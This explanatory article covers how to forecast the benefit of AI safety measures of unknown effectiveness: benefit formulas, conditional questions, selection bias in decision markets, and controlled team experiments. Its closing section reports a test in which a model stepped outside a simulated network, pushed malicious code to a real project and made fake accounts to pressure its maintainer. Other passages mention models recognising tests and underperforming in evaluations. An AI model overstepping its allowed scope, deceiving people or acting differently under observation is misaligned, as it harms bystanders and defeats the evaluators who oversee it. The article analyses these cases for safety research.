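# Forecasting the benefits of AI safety measures whose effectiveness is unknown

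## What it means to forecast the benefit of a safety measure

An AI safety measure is anything people do to make harm from artificial intelligence less likely or less severe. Examples include a filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent, a test that a company runs before it releases a model, a rule about who may use a powerful system, and a law that requires developers to do any of these. Each measure costs money, takes time or makes AI less useful, so somebody has to judge beforehand what it would achieve. A forecast of benefit is a numerical estimate of how much lower the risk would be with the measure than without it.

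Forecasting the benefit of a safety measure requires a figure for how well the measure works, and for most AI safety measures nobody has one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science written for governments by more than 100 independent experts, concludes that evidence on the real-world effectiveness of AI risk management "remains limited". Governments face what the report calls an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench a measure that does not work, and waiting for better evidence leaves people exposed in the meantime. Without a known figure, forecasters assume a value for effectiveness, or several values from low to high, and work out what follows from each. How far readers can rely on the result depends first on what kind of statement it is.

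### Forecasts, conditional forecasts and projections

A forecast is a statement about what will happen, such as "There is a 2% chance of this harm in the next five years." The forecaster has to account for everything that could affect that chance, including uncertainty about what governments and companies will do. A conditional forecast assumes that some stated condition holds, such as "If the law passes, the chance is 1.5%." The forecaster then doesn't have to consider whether the law will pass, but still has to account for everything else, including how well the law would work.

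A projection also assumes values for the uncertain parts. For example, "If the law covers three quarters of the risk, and removes 40% of what it covers, the chance falls from 2% to 1.4%" is a projection. It only calculates what follows from its assumptions, so someone who finds the 40% absurd can still agree with it.

Epidemic modellers have had more practice than AI forecasters at distinguishing forecasts from "scenario projections". In *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024) explain that scenario projections give the probability of various outcomes if certain conditions hold, but usually leave out the probability of the conditions. They add that if a set of projections covers the important uncertainties, it can be turned into a forecast by giving each projection a probability and combining them using those probabilities as weights.

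Runge and colleagues also distinguish interventions, which a decision-maker controls, from uncertainties, which no one controls. Adopting a safety measure is an intervention. Its effectiveness is an uncertainty, even if a scenario sets it at 80%. Some quantities fall in between. The share of people who take a vaccine depends partly on what health agencies do and partly on how the public responds, and the share of AI developers who comply with a rule is similar.

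Usage varies, so when a writer uses the word "projection", it helps to check what they are holding fixed. *Redefining pandemic preparedness* describes a workshop where the modeller Marc Baguelin used "projection" only for an extrapolation in which present conditions stay constant, and "scenario" when the assumptions change.

### Efficacy and effectiveness

Efficacy is the share of the targeted harm that a measure removes under test conditions. Effectiveness is the share of the risk that it removes in actual use, where it is in force. For vaccines, WHO's *What is COVID-19 vaccine efficacy?* explains that efficacy describes protection in a trial and effectiveness describes protection outside one. Efficacy can overstate how well a vaccine works in actual use. *What is the difference between efficacy and effectiveness?*, from the vaccine alliance Gavi, points out that trial organisers control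 the conditions closely and often leave out people with underlying health problems.

Both figures are relative, which often confuses people. An efficacy of 80% means that vaccinated participants had an 80% lower risk of falling ill than those who got the placebo. Yale Medicine stresses that it does not mean a vaccinated person has a 20% chance of falling ill. The same vaccine would prevent 8 cases per 1,000 people if 10 of them would otherwise catch the disease, and 80 cases if 100 would. No one can therefore state the benefit of a measure without first stating the risk without it.

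Jung, Loo and colleagues (2024), in *Potential impact of annual vaccination with reformulated COVID-19 vaccines*, made a complete forecast of this kind for the United States. Eight modelling teams projected hospital admissions and deaths over two years. They assumed that each year's new vaccine would initially be 65% effective against symptomatic disease, a figure the study derived from an earlier vaccine's 60% effectiveness against emergency visits. They also assumed that coverage would match uptake of the first booster: 9% of children, 33% of adults under 65 and 65% of older people. Nobody knew how fast the virus would evolve away from the vaccine, so the teams modelled a slow case (20% a year) and a fast one (50% a year). In the slow case, effectiveness falls from 65% to 52% after a year, not counting any fading of immunity. In the fast case, they projected that vaccinating only older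 people would prevent 33,000 deaths over the two years, and that vaccinating every eligible age group would prevent 49,000.

Multiplying coverage by effectiveness can overstate a measure's benefit. Coverage of 65% times effectiveness of 65% suggests that the vaccine would prevent about 42% of illness among older people. Yet in the fast case, Jung and colleagues projected only a 13% fall in deaths when older people alone got the vaccine. The two figures need not match, because illness and death are different outcomes, but the models also contain reasons for a lower figure. The vaccine arrives each September, people take it up gradually, protection fades, the virus evolves, and some of the deaths are among younger people. A two-year forecast should therefore use the measure's average effectiveness over the two years, because its peak effectiveness will usually be too high.

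### The benefit formula

In the simplest case, the benefit of a safety measure is a product of three numbers:

**Benefit = baseline risk × coverage × effectiveness**

Baseline risk is the probability of the harm over a stated period without the measure, and the benefit is the number of percentage points by which the measure lowers it. Coverage is the share of the baseline risk that arises where the measure is in force. The share of companies or users that have the measure may be a poor guide to coverage. For example, a safeguard at firms that serve 95% of users could cover half the risk or less if people who mean harm go to the firms that serve the other 5%. Open-weight models make this a practical worry because anyone can download them and run them privately, and users can remove their safeguards more easily.

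The example used from here on has invented numbers. A serious harm has a baseline risk of 2% over five years, and a proposed measure would have a coverage of 75%. Nobody knows the measure's effectiveness, so the forecaster tries 10%, 40% and 80%. A branch is one complete set of assumptions, together with the result that follows from it.

| Branch | Effectiveness | Benefit (percentage points) | Remaining risk |
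|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 10% | 0.15 | 1.85% |
| Central | 40% | 0.6 | 1.4% |
| Optimistic | 80% | 1.2 | 0.8% |

The projected benefit in the best branch is eight times that in the worst, and the whole difference comes from the measure's effectiveness, the one number nobody has measured. Even a perfect measure would remove only 1.5 points of risk, because a quarter of the risk arises where the measure does not apply. Turning the table's three projections into a forecast requires weighting them. With weights of 40%, 40% and 20% for the pessimistic, central and optimistic branches, which are also invented, the expected benefit is 0.54 points. A reader who sees only that figure cannot tell that the pessimistic branch was given the same weight as the central one.

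Public health planners have used a fuller version of this formula for years. The Lives Saved Tool, a computer model that a team at Johns Hopkins University maintains, estimates how many deaths of mothers and children a health programme would prevent. *A cost-effectiveness analysis of maternal and neonatal health interventions in Ethiopia* sets out its equation:

Deaths prevented = N × I × (P1 − P0) × AF ÷ (1 − I × P0)

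N is the present number of deaths, AF the fraction of them due to the relevant cause, I the effectiveness of the intervention, P0 its present coverage and P1 its target coverage. The divisor is needed because present coverage already prevents some deaths, and dividing by it gives the number that would occur with no coverage. If present coverage is zero and the cause accounts for every death, the equation reduces to the simple product above.

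The correction matters for AI because developers often have part of a measure in place before anyone proposes to require it. Suppose the 2% in the running example already reflected the measure covering 25% of the risk, and a law would raise coverage to 75%. At 40% effectiveness, the law would remove 2% × 40% × 50% ÷ 0.9, or about 0.44 percentage points, while the simple formula gives 0.6.

In *The role of modeling in evaluation of maternal and child health programs*, Walker and Tam (2022) describe the Lives Saved Tool, a model of more than 80 health interventions. All of them have evidence of efficacy, an advantage that an AI forecaster lacks. Even so, Walker and Tam call the tool's estimates a best-case scenario.

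### Why effectiveness is harder to know for AI

Researchers can measure a vaccine's benefit by comparing the number of cases in two groups, but the most serious AI harms have no cases to count. A harm with a 2% chance of occurring over five years would happen about once in 250 years at that rate, so even with a century of records, researchers could hardly distinguish a measure that removes 10% of the risk from one that removes 80%. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the evidence is robust for some harms that already happen, such as those from AI-generated media. For risks that depend on future capabilities, researchers rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Where incidents occur, patchy reporting makes it hard to see whether precautions reduced them.

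AI systems also change while people are still studying them. The best models improve from month to month, while major laws take years. Some rules identify powerful models by how much computing was used to train them, but developers have since found ways to make a model more capable by using more computing when it answers a question, which a training threshold does not count. Vaccine modellers also face drift, but Jung and colleagues could at least bound it between two annual rates. Nobody has comparable rates for how quickly an AI safeguard becomes less effective.

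Unlike a virus in a clinical trial, an AI model may behave differently because it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models that increasingly distinguish test settings from real use, and experiments in which models performed below their ability during evaluations. Tests can also miss problems for more ordinary reasons. In one experiment the report cites, language models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed. A safety test of this kind measures efficacy, which could differ greatly from effectiveness in real use.

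People also sometimes respond to added safety by taking more risks, which psychologists call risk compensation or the Peltzman effect. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), which tests language models for human biases, cites a review that found the effect in some contexts but not others, depending on factors such as how visible the measure is and how much control people have over the situation. Nearly all of that research concerns personal injury and health, so we can only guess how far AI developers would behave the same way.

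Companies may also respond to a rule for commercial reasons. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a regulator that sets a minimum safety standard, a company that builds a general-purpose system, and a specialist firm that adapts the system to a particular use. The two firms agree in advance how to split the revenue. In this model, weak regulation can backfire, while suitable standards for both firms make the product safer and better than it would be without regulation. A strategic model can show that backfiring is possible but not how common it is. Still, backfiring means an effectiveness below zero, which none of the three branches in the running example allows for.

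*AI Safety* (2024) makes the more radical philosophical argument that a safety measure can do harm even when it works exactly as intended. A climber who is bound to fall is better off without chalk, because chalk lets her get higher first. Similarly, if AI systems are growing more powerful, more powerful systems do more damage when they fail, and a safety measure only postpones the first failure, then the measure makes things worse. The argument's weak point is its assumption that a failure must come. If a measure permanently prevents some failures, that benefit may outweigh the greater severity of the rest. But the argument does expose a limit of the formula, which includes the probability of a harm but not its severity.

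### Who makes these forecasts

Forecasting institutes question panels of experts and of people with a good record of prediction. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI is to kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance at 1% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and at 5% if it is rapid. These forecasts are conditional on the pace of progress. Forecasts can also be conditional on a safety measure, and forecasters have already asked experts about biological risk with and without safeguards. Economists study how costs and incentives change what a rule achieves, and individual researchers model how far safety research might lower the risk.

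Governments, funders and companies use forecasts of a safety measure's benefit to choose between measures or decide whether to require one. A forecast of risk alone is little help with these decisions. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the policy research organisation RAND, that decision-makers have underused forecasts partly because they can't learn much from a 20% chance of some event about whether their own actions would shift it. They recommend conditional questions instead.

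*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to ask such a question about AI safety measures in general. It surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of risk. The experts gave probabilities of catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion, first with no additional measures and then with "pragmatic mitigations". For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, the average probability fell from 21.5% to about 12%, so the measures would remove about 44% of the risk. In the formula, this figure is coverage multiplied by effectiveness, and the survey gives no way to separate the two. It is also unclear which measures would produce this reduction, because Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short, and they acknowledge that experts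 may have imagined different policies.

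## Writing a question that isolates the effect of the measure

A vague condition, like the one in Saeri and colleagues' survey, is a particular problem in a forecast of benefit, because if forecasters read it differently, their average mixes the benefits of several measures. Careful wording can prevent this, but it cannot by itself solve the problem that people tend to adopt safety measures in different circumstances from those in which they go without them.

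### What the question has to fix

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Jason Abaluck (2026) proposes that regulators intervene when the forecast probability of a disaster gets too high. AI models with access to the leading companies' code and research notes would make the forecasts. A forecast with legal consequences has to be as exact as a contract on a betting exchange, so Abaluck lists five components that every question must fix. The table compares his example, which concerns a future OpenAI model, with an invented question on the same subject: "If AI companies neglect safety, will AI cause a biological disaster?"

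| Component | Vague question | Abaluck's question |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning event | AI companies "neglect safety" | OpenAI opens GPT-7 to outside software developers before June 1, 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards |
| Outcome and severity | A "disaster" | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least 1 million people |
| Horizon | None | By June 1, 2029 |
| Population | None | People anywhere in the world |
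| Causal role of the model | "Cause" | Access to GPT-7 was necessary for the incident or contributed substantially to it |

Two forecasters could answer the vague question with 30% and 1% without disagreeing. The first may be thinking of a laboratory accident at any time this century, and the second of a pandemic in the next three years.

Abaluck designed the second question to measure danger. Using it to measure the benefit of the safeguards requires another version that is identical except that OpenAI does have the safeguards. Both versions must say exactly what the safeguards are. Abaluck gives three examples: training the model to refuse dangerous requests, checking the identity of customers who ask about high-risk biology, and giving different customers different levels of access. If OpenAI adopts only one of them, it is unclear which version applies.

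A fixed deadline can also distort the comparison if the safeguards delay the release. If OpenAI released GPT-7 in June 2027, people would have two years to misuse it before the deadline, but if preparing the safeguards delayed the release until May 2028, they would have only about one. The forecast risk would then be lower with the safeguards partly because some of the harm would fall after the deadline. Asking about the first 12 months after release, for example, avoids this.

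The last component is the most likely to mislead. Abaluck's question counts only incidents in which GPT-7 played a part. If the safeguards drove an attacker to another company's model and the attack went ahead, it would not be counted, and the safeguards would appear to have succeeded. This count is reasonable for a regulator deciding whether one company may release one model. To estimate the benefit to the public, the question should count incidents that involve any AI model, or even all biological incidents of that size. The wider count makes the difference between the two versions harder to see, because both then include many incidents that the safeguards could not have affected.

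### Risk given adoption and risk caused by adoption

Suppose a forecaster learns that OpenAI has released GPT-7 without the safeguards. Perhaps the company's tests showed that the model was no help with biology, in which case the risk is lower than the forecaster thought. Or perhaps the company is careless, and the risk is higher. In both cases the release is evidence about more than the missing safeguards, and a good forecaster will take that into account. Statisticians distinguish P(harm | adoption), the probability of harm once we learn that somebody has adopted the measure, from P(harm | do(adoption)), the probability of harm if we step in and impose it.

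An invented example shows how much they can differ. Suppose the world is equally likely to turn out alarming, with a 4% risk of some harm, or calm, with a 1% risk. Governments adopt a measure in 80% of alarming worlds and 20% of calm ones, because they are more likely to act when they see danger. The measure cuts the risk by a quarter, to 3% in alarming worlds and 0.75% in calm ones.

Since the two kinds of world are equally likely, 80% of the worlds with the measure are alarming and 20% are calm. The risk given adoption is 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 0.75% = 2.55%. Among worlds without the measure the proportions are reversed, and the risk is 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.6%. Both forecasts are correct, but subtracting one from the other would suggest that the measure adds 0.95 percentage points of risk, when adopting it everywhere rather than nowhere would cut the risk from 2.5% to 1.875%.

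| Comparison | Risk without the measure | Risk with it | Apparent benefit (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments adopt as they see fit | 1.6% | 2.55% | −0.95 |
| Nobody adopts, or everybody does | 2.5% | 1.875% | 0.625 |
| Alarming worlds only | 4% | 3% | 1 |
| Calm worlds only | 1% | 0.75% | 0.25 |

With these adoption rates, the measure would have to remove more than 53% of the risk for the first comparison to show any benefit. The comparison can also overstate the benefit. If careful governments were safer to begin with and quicker to adopt the measure, so that 20% of alarming worlds and 80% of calm ones had it, the forecasts would be 3.4% without it and 1.2% with it. The measure would then appear to reduce the risk by 2.2 percentage points, three and a half times its real benefit. A forecaster who doesn't know which kind of government tends to adopt the measure can't tell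 whether the comparison overstates or understates its benefit.

### Two exercises with real forecasters

In 2023 the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, held a two-day workshop called AI Pathways. They wanted to find the policies that would most reduce the risk from AI systems that people fail to control. About 20 people took part, including professional forecasters and experts on AI technology and policy. They started from four scenarios for 2030, identified the developments most likely to lead to each, and wrote forecasting questions about those developments. Some questions were about how likely a policy was if a certain event happened, and others were about how likely a dangerous development was with and without a policy.

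One such development was recursive self-improvement, in which AI agents built on language models repeatedly improve the software that runs them. The median forecast was 90% without restrictions on models' access to their own programming interfaces (APIs) and 67% with them. The participants also considered a US ban on publishing the most powerful models for anyone to download, which they called an export control. The median forecast was 60% with both policies and 90% with only one or neither.

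On average, only five or six people answered each question, so one person changing their answer could noticeably shift the median. Metaculus itself rated the forecasts as having low to moderate resilience. The published results also give 2027 as the deadline for the policies but no deadline for the self-improvement.

Taken together, the forecasts suggest that API restrictions alone would lower the probability by about 5 points, from 90% to 85%, rather than by 23 points. The participants gave API restrictions a 7% chance by 2027 and both policies together a 5% chance, so export controls would also exist in five out of seven cases with API restrictions. If the probability is 60% in those five cases and averages 67% over all seven, it must be about 85% in the two cases with API restrictions alone. Medians from a few people need not be consistent with each other, so the 5-point estimate is no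 more reliable than the 23-point one. But the calculation shows why anyone writing a question about one policy should specify what happens to the others.

The workshop participants also forecast the kind of adoption pattern that causes the problem in the invented example. They put the chance of US limits on computing power for AI training by 2025 at 30% if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first, and at 10% otherwise. They defined a moderate catastrophe broadly, as a disaster that led a senior official of one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to express concern in public. If they thought about API restrictions in the same way, their 67% applies to a world where something has probably already gone wrong, and it understates what the restrictions would achieve in an ordinary one.

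In *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for events that would change people's minds about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and 3 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of prediction) and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. While drafting each question, they imagined cases in which its wording would produce a false yes or a false no, which is an easy check for any conditional question. They then asked 8 superforecasters and 11 experts how likely the most promising events were, and how likely extinction would be if each event happened. Four to six experts answered each question.

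Of the events that could happen by 2030, both groups found what the study calls an "administrative disempowerment warning shot" the most informative. This would happen if, for instance, AI systems kept at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The experts' average probability of extinction was 16.8%. On average, they would multiply their estimate by 1.9 if the event happened, which would raise the group's average to about 32%.

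The event could raise the estimate by showing that AI is more dangerous than people had thought. It could also lower the risk by frightening governments into action, and in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* some forecasters expected warning events to bring in protective rules before a catastrophe. The factor of 1.9 combines all such effects. McCaslin and colleagues allowed the links in their trees to be causal or non-causal, and did not ask the experts which they had in mind. The distinction hardly matters when the event is used as a warning sign, but someone proposing a law to stop AI systems from interfering in elections needs to know it, because if the interference is mainly a symptom of dangerous AI, preventing it would leave most of the danger in place.

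McCaslin and colleagues asked forecasters how their risk estimates would change if, by 2070, no AI system were both generally capable and aligned, meaning that it reliably does what people intend. The experts multiplied their estimates by 1.5. The superforecasters multiplied theirs by 0.8, so on average a failure to produce such a system made them less worried. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that this is because a world without aligned general AI may well have no general AI at all. A forecaster who took the 0.8 as the effect of alignment work would conclude that the work increases risk.

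In samples this small, one forecaster can also distort the average. For the election-type event, the superforecasters' average multiplier was 13.4, far above the experts'. One superforecaster went from 0.1% to 10%, a hundredfold rise, while the other seven averaged about 1, or no change.

### The dispute over decision markets

Betting markets are an alternative to surveys that rewards relevant knowledge and penalises guessing. The economist Robin Hanson has argued since 1999 that organisations should use them to make decisions. Under his proposed system, futarchy, elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and speculators would bet on which policies would raise it. Open Philanthropy (2014) describes a smaller application, in which an aid organisation could set up markets on how much each proposed project would reduce deaths, then fund the project with the best forecast.

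These markets rely on conditional bets. A trader might pay 12 cents for a contract that pays $1 if a harm occurs, with all bets refunded if the government doesn't adopt the policy. If the price settles at 12 cents, traders think the probability of harm given the policy is about 12%. A second market, which refunds all bets if the government does adopt the policy, gives the probability of harm without it.

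The blogger Dynomight (2022), in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, objects that prices in conditional prediction markets only show which outcomes go along with a policy, not which ones it causes. In a market that used points instead of money, traders put the chance that someone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat in 2022 at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine. The prices implied a 5.4% chance if it did not. A no-fly zone might well have increased the danger, since NATO and Russian aircraft could have clashed. But declaring one would also have revealed that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people thought and likely to take other risks, which could also explain the gap between the two probabilities.

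Hanson's slides for a much earlier talk, *Conditional Markets*, list "decision selection bias" among the potential problems. So both sides accept that the bias exists, but they disagree about whether a well-run market can avoid it.

Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that a market can favour the worse option even when the market itself makes the decision and no leader's hidden motives can affect it. The example uses two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price, pays $1 for heads, and refunds bets on the other coin. Coin A is the better choice, but a trader should pay more for coin B, because the trader will get a refund if other traders discover that it always lands tails and its price falls. If they discover that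 it always lands heads, its price will rise and the bet will pay off.

Dynomight also proves that no change to the payouts can fix this as long as bets are refunded below some price. Two traders may agree about everything that follows a high price but disagree about what the policy would do after a low one. Since both get refunds after a low price, any payout rule gives them the same incentive to bet, even though their overall views of the policy differ.

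*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* describes how Bolton Bailey, a user of the forecasting site Manifold, then tried the coins in a real market. Bailey promised to reveal the truth about coin B a day before trading closed. Traders priced B well above A until the announcement, as Dynomight had predicted, and priced both coins correctly afterward.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson argues that the experiment shows how to avoid the bias, which arises only when traders set prices, new information arrives, and someone then makes the decision. An organiser can prevent it by announcing when the decision will be made and letting people with inside information trade. If nobody knows when that will be, the organiser can open a new market just before each possible decision time, with "wait" as one of the options. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson adds that even when events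 do happen in that order, the bias is rarely large enough to reverse the market's advice.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* rejects this reply because the market's decision itself carries information. Suppose a market decides whether to approve an economic rescue package. Traders may believe that the market will approve it only if many of them privately expect a crisis. They will then predict bad times if the package is approved and good times if it is rejected, so the market may reject a useful package. The effect is strongest when nobody knows much about the economy, which is when a market would be most valuable. The essay's real-world evidence is thin. It cites a study of the car maker Ford, whose conditional markets on new features were too optimistic at low and middling prices. However, Ford may have cancelled some of those markets instead of settling them, which could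 also explain the result.

The argument shows that the bias can arise without any outside influence, but not how often it would. Either way, Hanson's remedy seems poorly suited to AI safety measures, because a law takes months or years to pass, new incidents and models appear in the meantime, and developers know things about their unreleased systems that most traders don't. A market on a proposed pause in AI development would very likely show a high risk given a pause, because frightened governments would choose to pause.

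### Three ways to separate the effect

The easiest way to remove the bias is to tell forecasters to suppose that the measure takes effect on a certain date for reasons unrelated to how dangerous AI then seems, and that everything up to that date has gone as they would otherwise expect. In the invented example, they should then treat alarming and calm worlds as equally likely and arrive at 1.875% with the measure and 2.5% without. Surveys, such as those on biological risk, can use this form, but betting markets can't because a contract has to settle on something that actually happens.

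Stipulation depends on forecasters following the instruction, and nobody can check whether they did. They must also imagine how a measure would work when nobody had a reason to adopt it. Companies might ignore a rule adopted in a calm year but obey the same rule after a disaster. The question should therefore specify who enforces the measure and how strictly, or forecasters will make different assumptions.

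Random adoption removes the bias without relying on anyone's imagination. Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die before a decision. If it lands on 1 to 19, everyone gets their money back and the decision-maker chooses freely, perhaps using the market's prices. If it lands on 20, the bets stand and a coin flip determines the decision. Since the coin flip is independent of the state of the world, traders have to estimate the effect of the policy itself.

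The bets must stand only when the decision is random. Suppose governments in the example let a coin decide 5% of the time, but all bets stood. They would adopt the measure in 78.5% of alarming worlds instead of 80%, and in 21.5% of calm ones instead of 20%. The forecasts would be 2.52% with the measure and 1.65% without it, which is almost as misleading as before.

Hanson would randomise in one direction only, by rejecting about 5% of the proposals that would otherwise have passed, so that nobody has to carry out a policy they consider bad. Forecasters can then compare the random rejections with the proposals that go through, because the two groups are comparable. In the example, the risk would be 3.4% for the rejected proposals and 2.55% for those that go through, a benefit of 0.85 percentage points. This is larger than the 0.625 points from adopting the measure everywhere because it applies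 only to the places that want the measure, which are mostly alarming. The larger figure is more useful to a government that is about to adopt the measure.

Incentives are another reason to choose at random. Chen, Kash and colleagues explain in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that only predictions about the chosen action can be checked, which can give experts a reason to misreport. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) describes the standard solution, which is to give every option some chance of being chosen. The drawback is that the decision-maker must occasionally take an option that is forecast to be worse.

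Making random decisions very rare reduces that drawback but creates others. *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* proposes a random decision 0.1% of the time. Traders have little incentive to place a bet with a 99.9% chance of cancellation, so an organiser who would normally offer $10,000 to attract them has to offer $10 million, though the organiser almost always gets it back. Insurance could cover the rare payout. Manipulation is a more serious worry. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* describes a hypothetical contractor bidding for public work in a system where 1% of bets stand and officials follow the market prices in 80% of the other cases. The contractor could risk about 160 times the value of the contract to push up its own market price and still break even. Defenders reply that larger subsidies would attract equally large bets against the contractor. *Carroll Mechanisms*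 (2026), which reviews earlier research, still describes basing real decisions on such markets as a hard problem.

Random adoption also needs the consent of whoever makes the decision. A company could assign a new safeguard to randomly chosen users and compare rates of minor misuse, but a legislature is unlikely to decide at random whether to pass a national AI law. The outcome of a very close vote, however, can be almost random. Hanson has suggested election markets in which bets stand only if the vote is nearly tied, and the same approach could work for a bill that passes or fails by one vote. Dynomight warns that even then, a narrow result can have effects of its own, such as riots over who won.

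The remaining approach is to describe the state of the world just before the decision and ask for the risk in that state with and without the measure. In the example, the forecasts for alarming worlds are 4% without the measure and 3% with it, and those for calm worlds are 1% and 0.75%. Averaging the two benefits gives the true benefit of 0.625 percentage points. Hanson's market just before each decision does something similar, because by then the traders should know what the decision-maker knows. The description must include whatever affects both adoption and risk, and leave out anything the measure would change. For instance, a question that fixed the number of AI incidents in the year after adoption would hide the benefit of a measure that works by preventing incidents.

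A rough description is not enough to isolate the measure's effect. Suppose forecasters know only the result of a published safety test that identifies alarming and calm worlds correctly 80% of the time, while governments respond to the true state. After an alarming result, the risk is 2.87% with the measure and 2.5% without it, so the measure still looks harmful, as it does after a calm result. Even if the test were right 95% of the time, forecasters would estimate an average benefit of only 0.2 percentage points, about a third of the real one.

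For a one-off law, the best available question will usually stipulate that the law is adopted and describe the world on the day before. The description might cover the best models' abilities, the incidents so far and the precautions companies already take. Forecasters would then estimate the risk over the following five years with the law and without it. They can disagree about how dangerous that world is and still answer a question about the same law.

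Abaluck considered asking about the effects of policies but decided against it. Abaluck accepts that such forecasts would in principle be more useful to regulators, who want to know how far each possible rule would change the risk, but the answers would depend heavily on the details of the rule. Abaluck therefore prefers to forecast the risk if companies carry on with their current plans, which can show that some action is needed but not which action is right. The assumption that the plans continue matters because a forecaster who expected regulators to respond to a high number would give a lower one. This forecast provides a baseline risk for estimating a measure's benefit, but the forecaster still has to estimate how much of that risk the measure would remove.

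## Finding a range for effectiveness from tests, trials and limits

Controlled experiments give the strongest evidence of how well a safety measure works, at least under the conditions of the experiment, because they can use random assignment. Random assignment is easy in a laboratory, but governments will rarely accept it for a law. Few AI safety measures have been studied in controlled experiments. For the rest, forecasters rely on tests of safeguards, expert ratings, or limits that hold however well the measure works.

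### Controlled experiments

Companies increasingly use AI models as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, and sometimes combine several agents into a team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) tested whether models that act safely alone also do so in teams, and which arrangements make teams safer. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. In the other task, agents built a news recommender that was supposed to attract many views but show little misinformation, and it was also impossible to meet both goals.

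The basic team had a manager and eight programmers. Other teams also had a group chat, reviewers, a written safety specification, or a safety lead (one agent with authority to fix a safety problem anywhere in the program). The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Claude models. They assigned the arrangements at random, so the arrangements caused the differences below.

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Fall in misinformation (percentage points) |
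|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |

All figures are relative to the basic team. The chat's effect on sepsis and the lead's effect on misinformation could be due to chance. Reviews did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems.

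A forecaster can convert these gains into an efficacy by dividing them by the harm that the basic team did. About 25% of the basic team's recommendations were misinformation, and the lead and document together reduced that by 8.5 points, or about a third. But the test contained too few accurate articles to fill the list, so at least 10% of any full list had to be misinformation. A team could therefore avoid only about 15 points, and the lead and document removed 57% of those. A forecaster could defend either figure, but has to use a third if the baseline risk includes all the misinformation and 57% if it includes only the avoidable part.

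The results also varied greatly between models and tasks, so a result for one model on one task is a poor guide to others. On the sepsis task, the lead and document raised the share of cases caught by 84 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model, which means they removed at least 84% of its missed cases. The gain for Opus 4.1 was 11 points. On the recommender task, Mythos Preview gained only 3.5 points, because its basic team was already almost as safe as a single agent.

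Knowing why a measure works can help predict where else it will work. Agents in the basic sepsis teams often kept to their own part of the program, and none tested the whole. Srinivasan and colleagues estimate that 76% of the safety lead's effect came from teams testing, finding harm and trying to fix it more often. A forecaster might therefore expect a safety lead to help wherever agents neglect the whole system, but the same behaviour explained little of the gains on the recommender task. The 76% is also less certain than the effect itself, because the researchers observed this behaviour but did not assign it.

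A forecaster who uses such a result as the effectiveness of a real safety measure has to assume that the serious harm would come from the same kind of neglect, and that companies would use the arrangement even when it costs them money. A program that treats every patient catches every case of sepsis, so part of the gain in safety may come simply from a decision to spend more.

### When a model recognises the test

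In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, ran cybersecurity tests on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model was supposed to attack only a simulated network. AISI (2026) reports that it instead submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of the 43 runs.

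When AISI recreated the situation in simulations, newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also mentioned more often in their output that they were in a test. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from recognizing the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). This matters a lot to a forecaster because only better training would make the models safer in real use.

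Anthropic also restarted the test from a point partway through the original run. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays and three other models did so in 0% to 13%. If a new training method cut the attack rate in such a replay from 83% to 13%, its apparent efficacy would be 84%. But the retrained model might have recognised the test in half of the runs and never attacked in those. It would then have attacked in 26% of the others, and the training would remove only 69% of attacks in real use, where there is no test to recognise. The training would remove only 22% of attacks if the model recognised the test in 80% of the runs, and none if it did so in about 84%.

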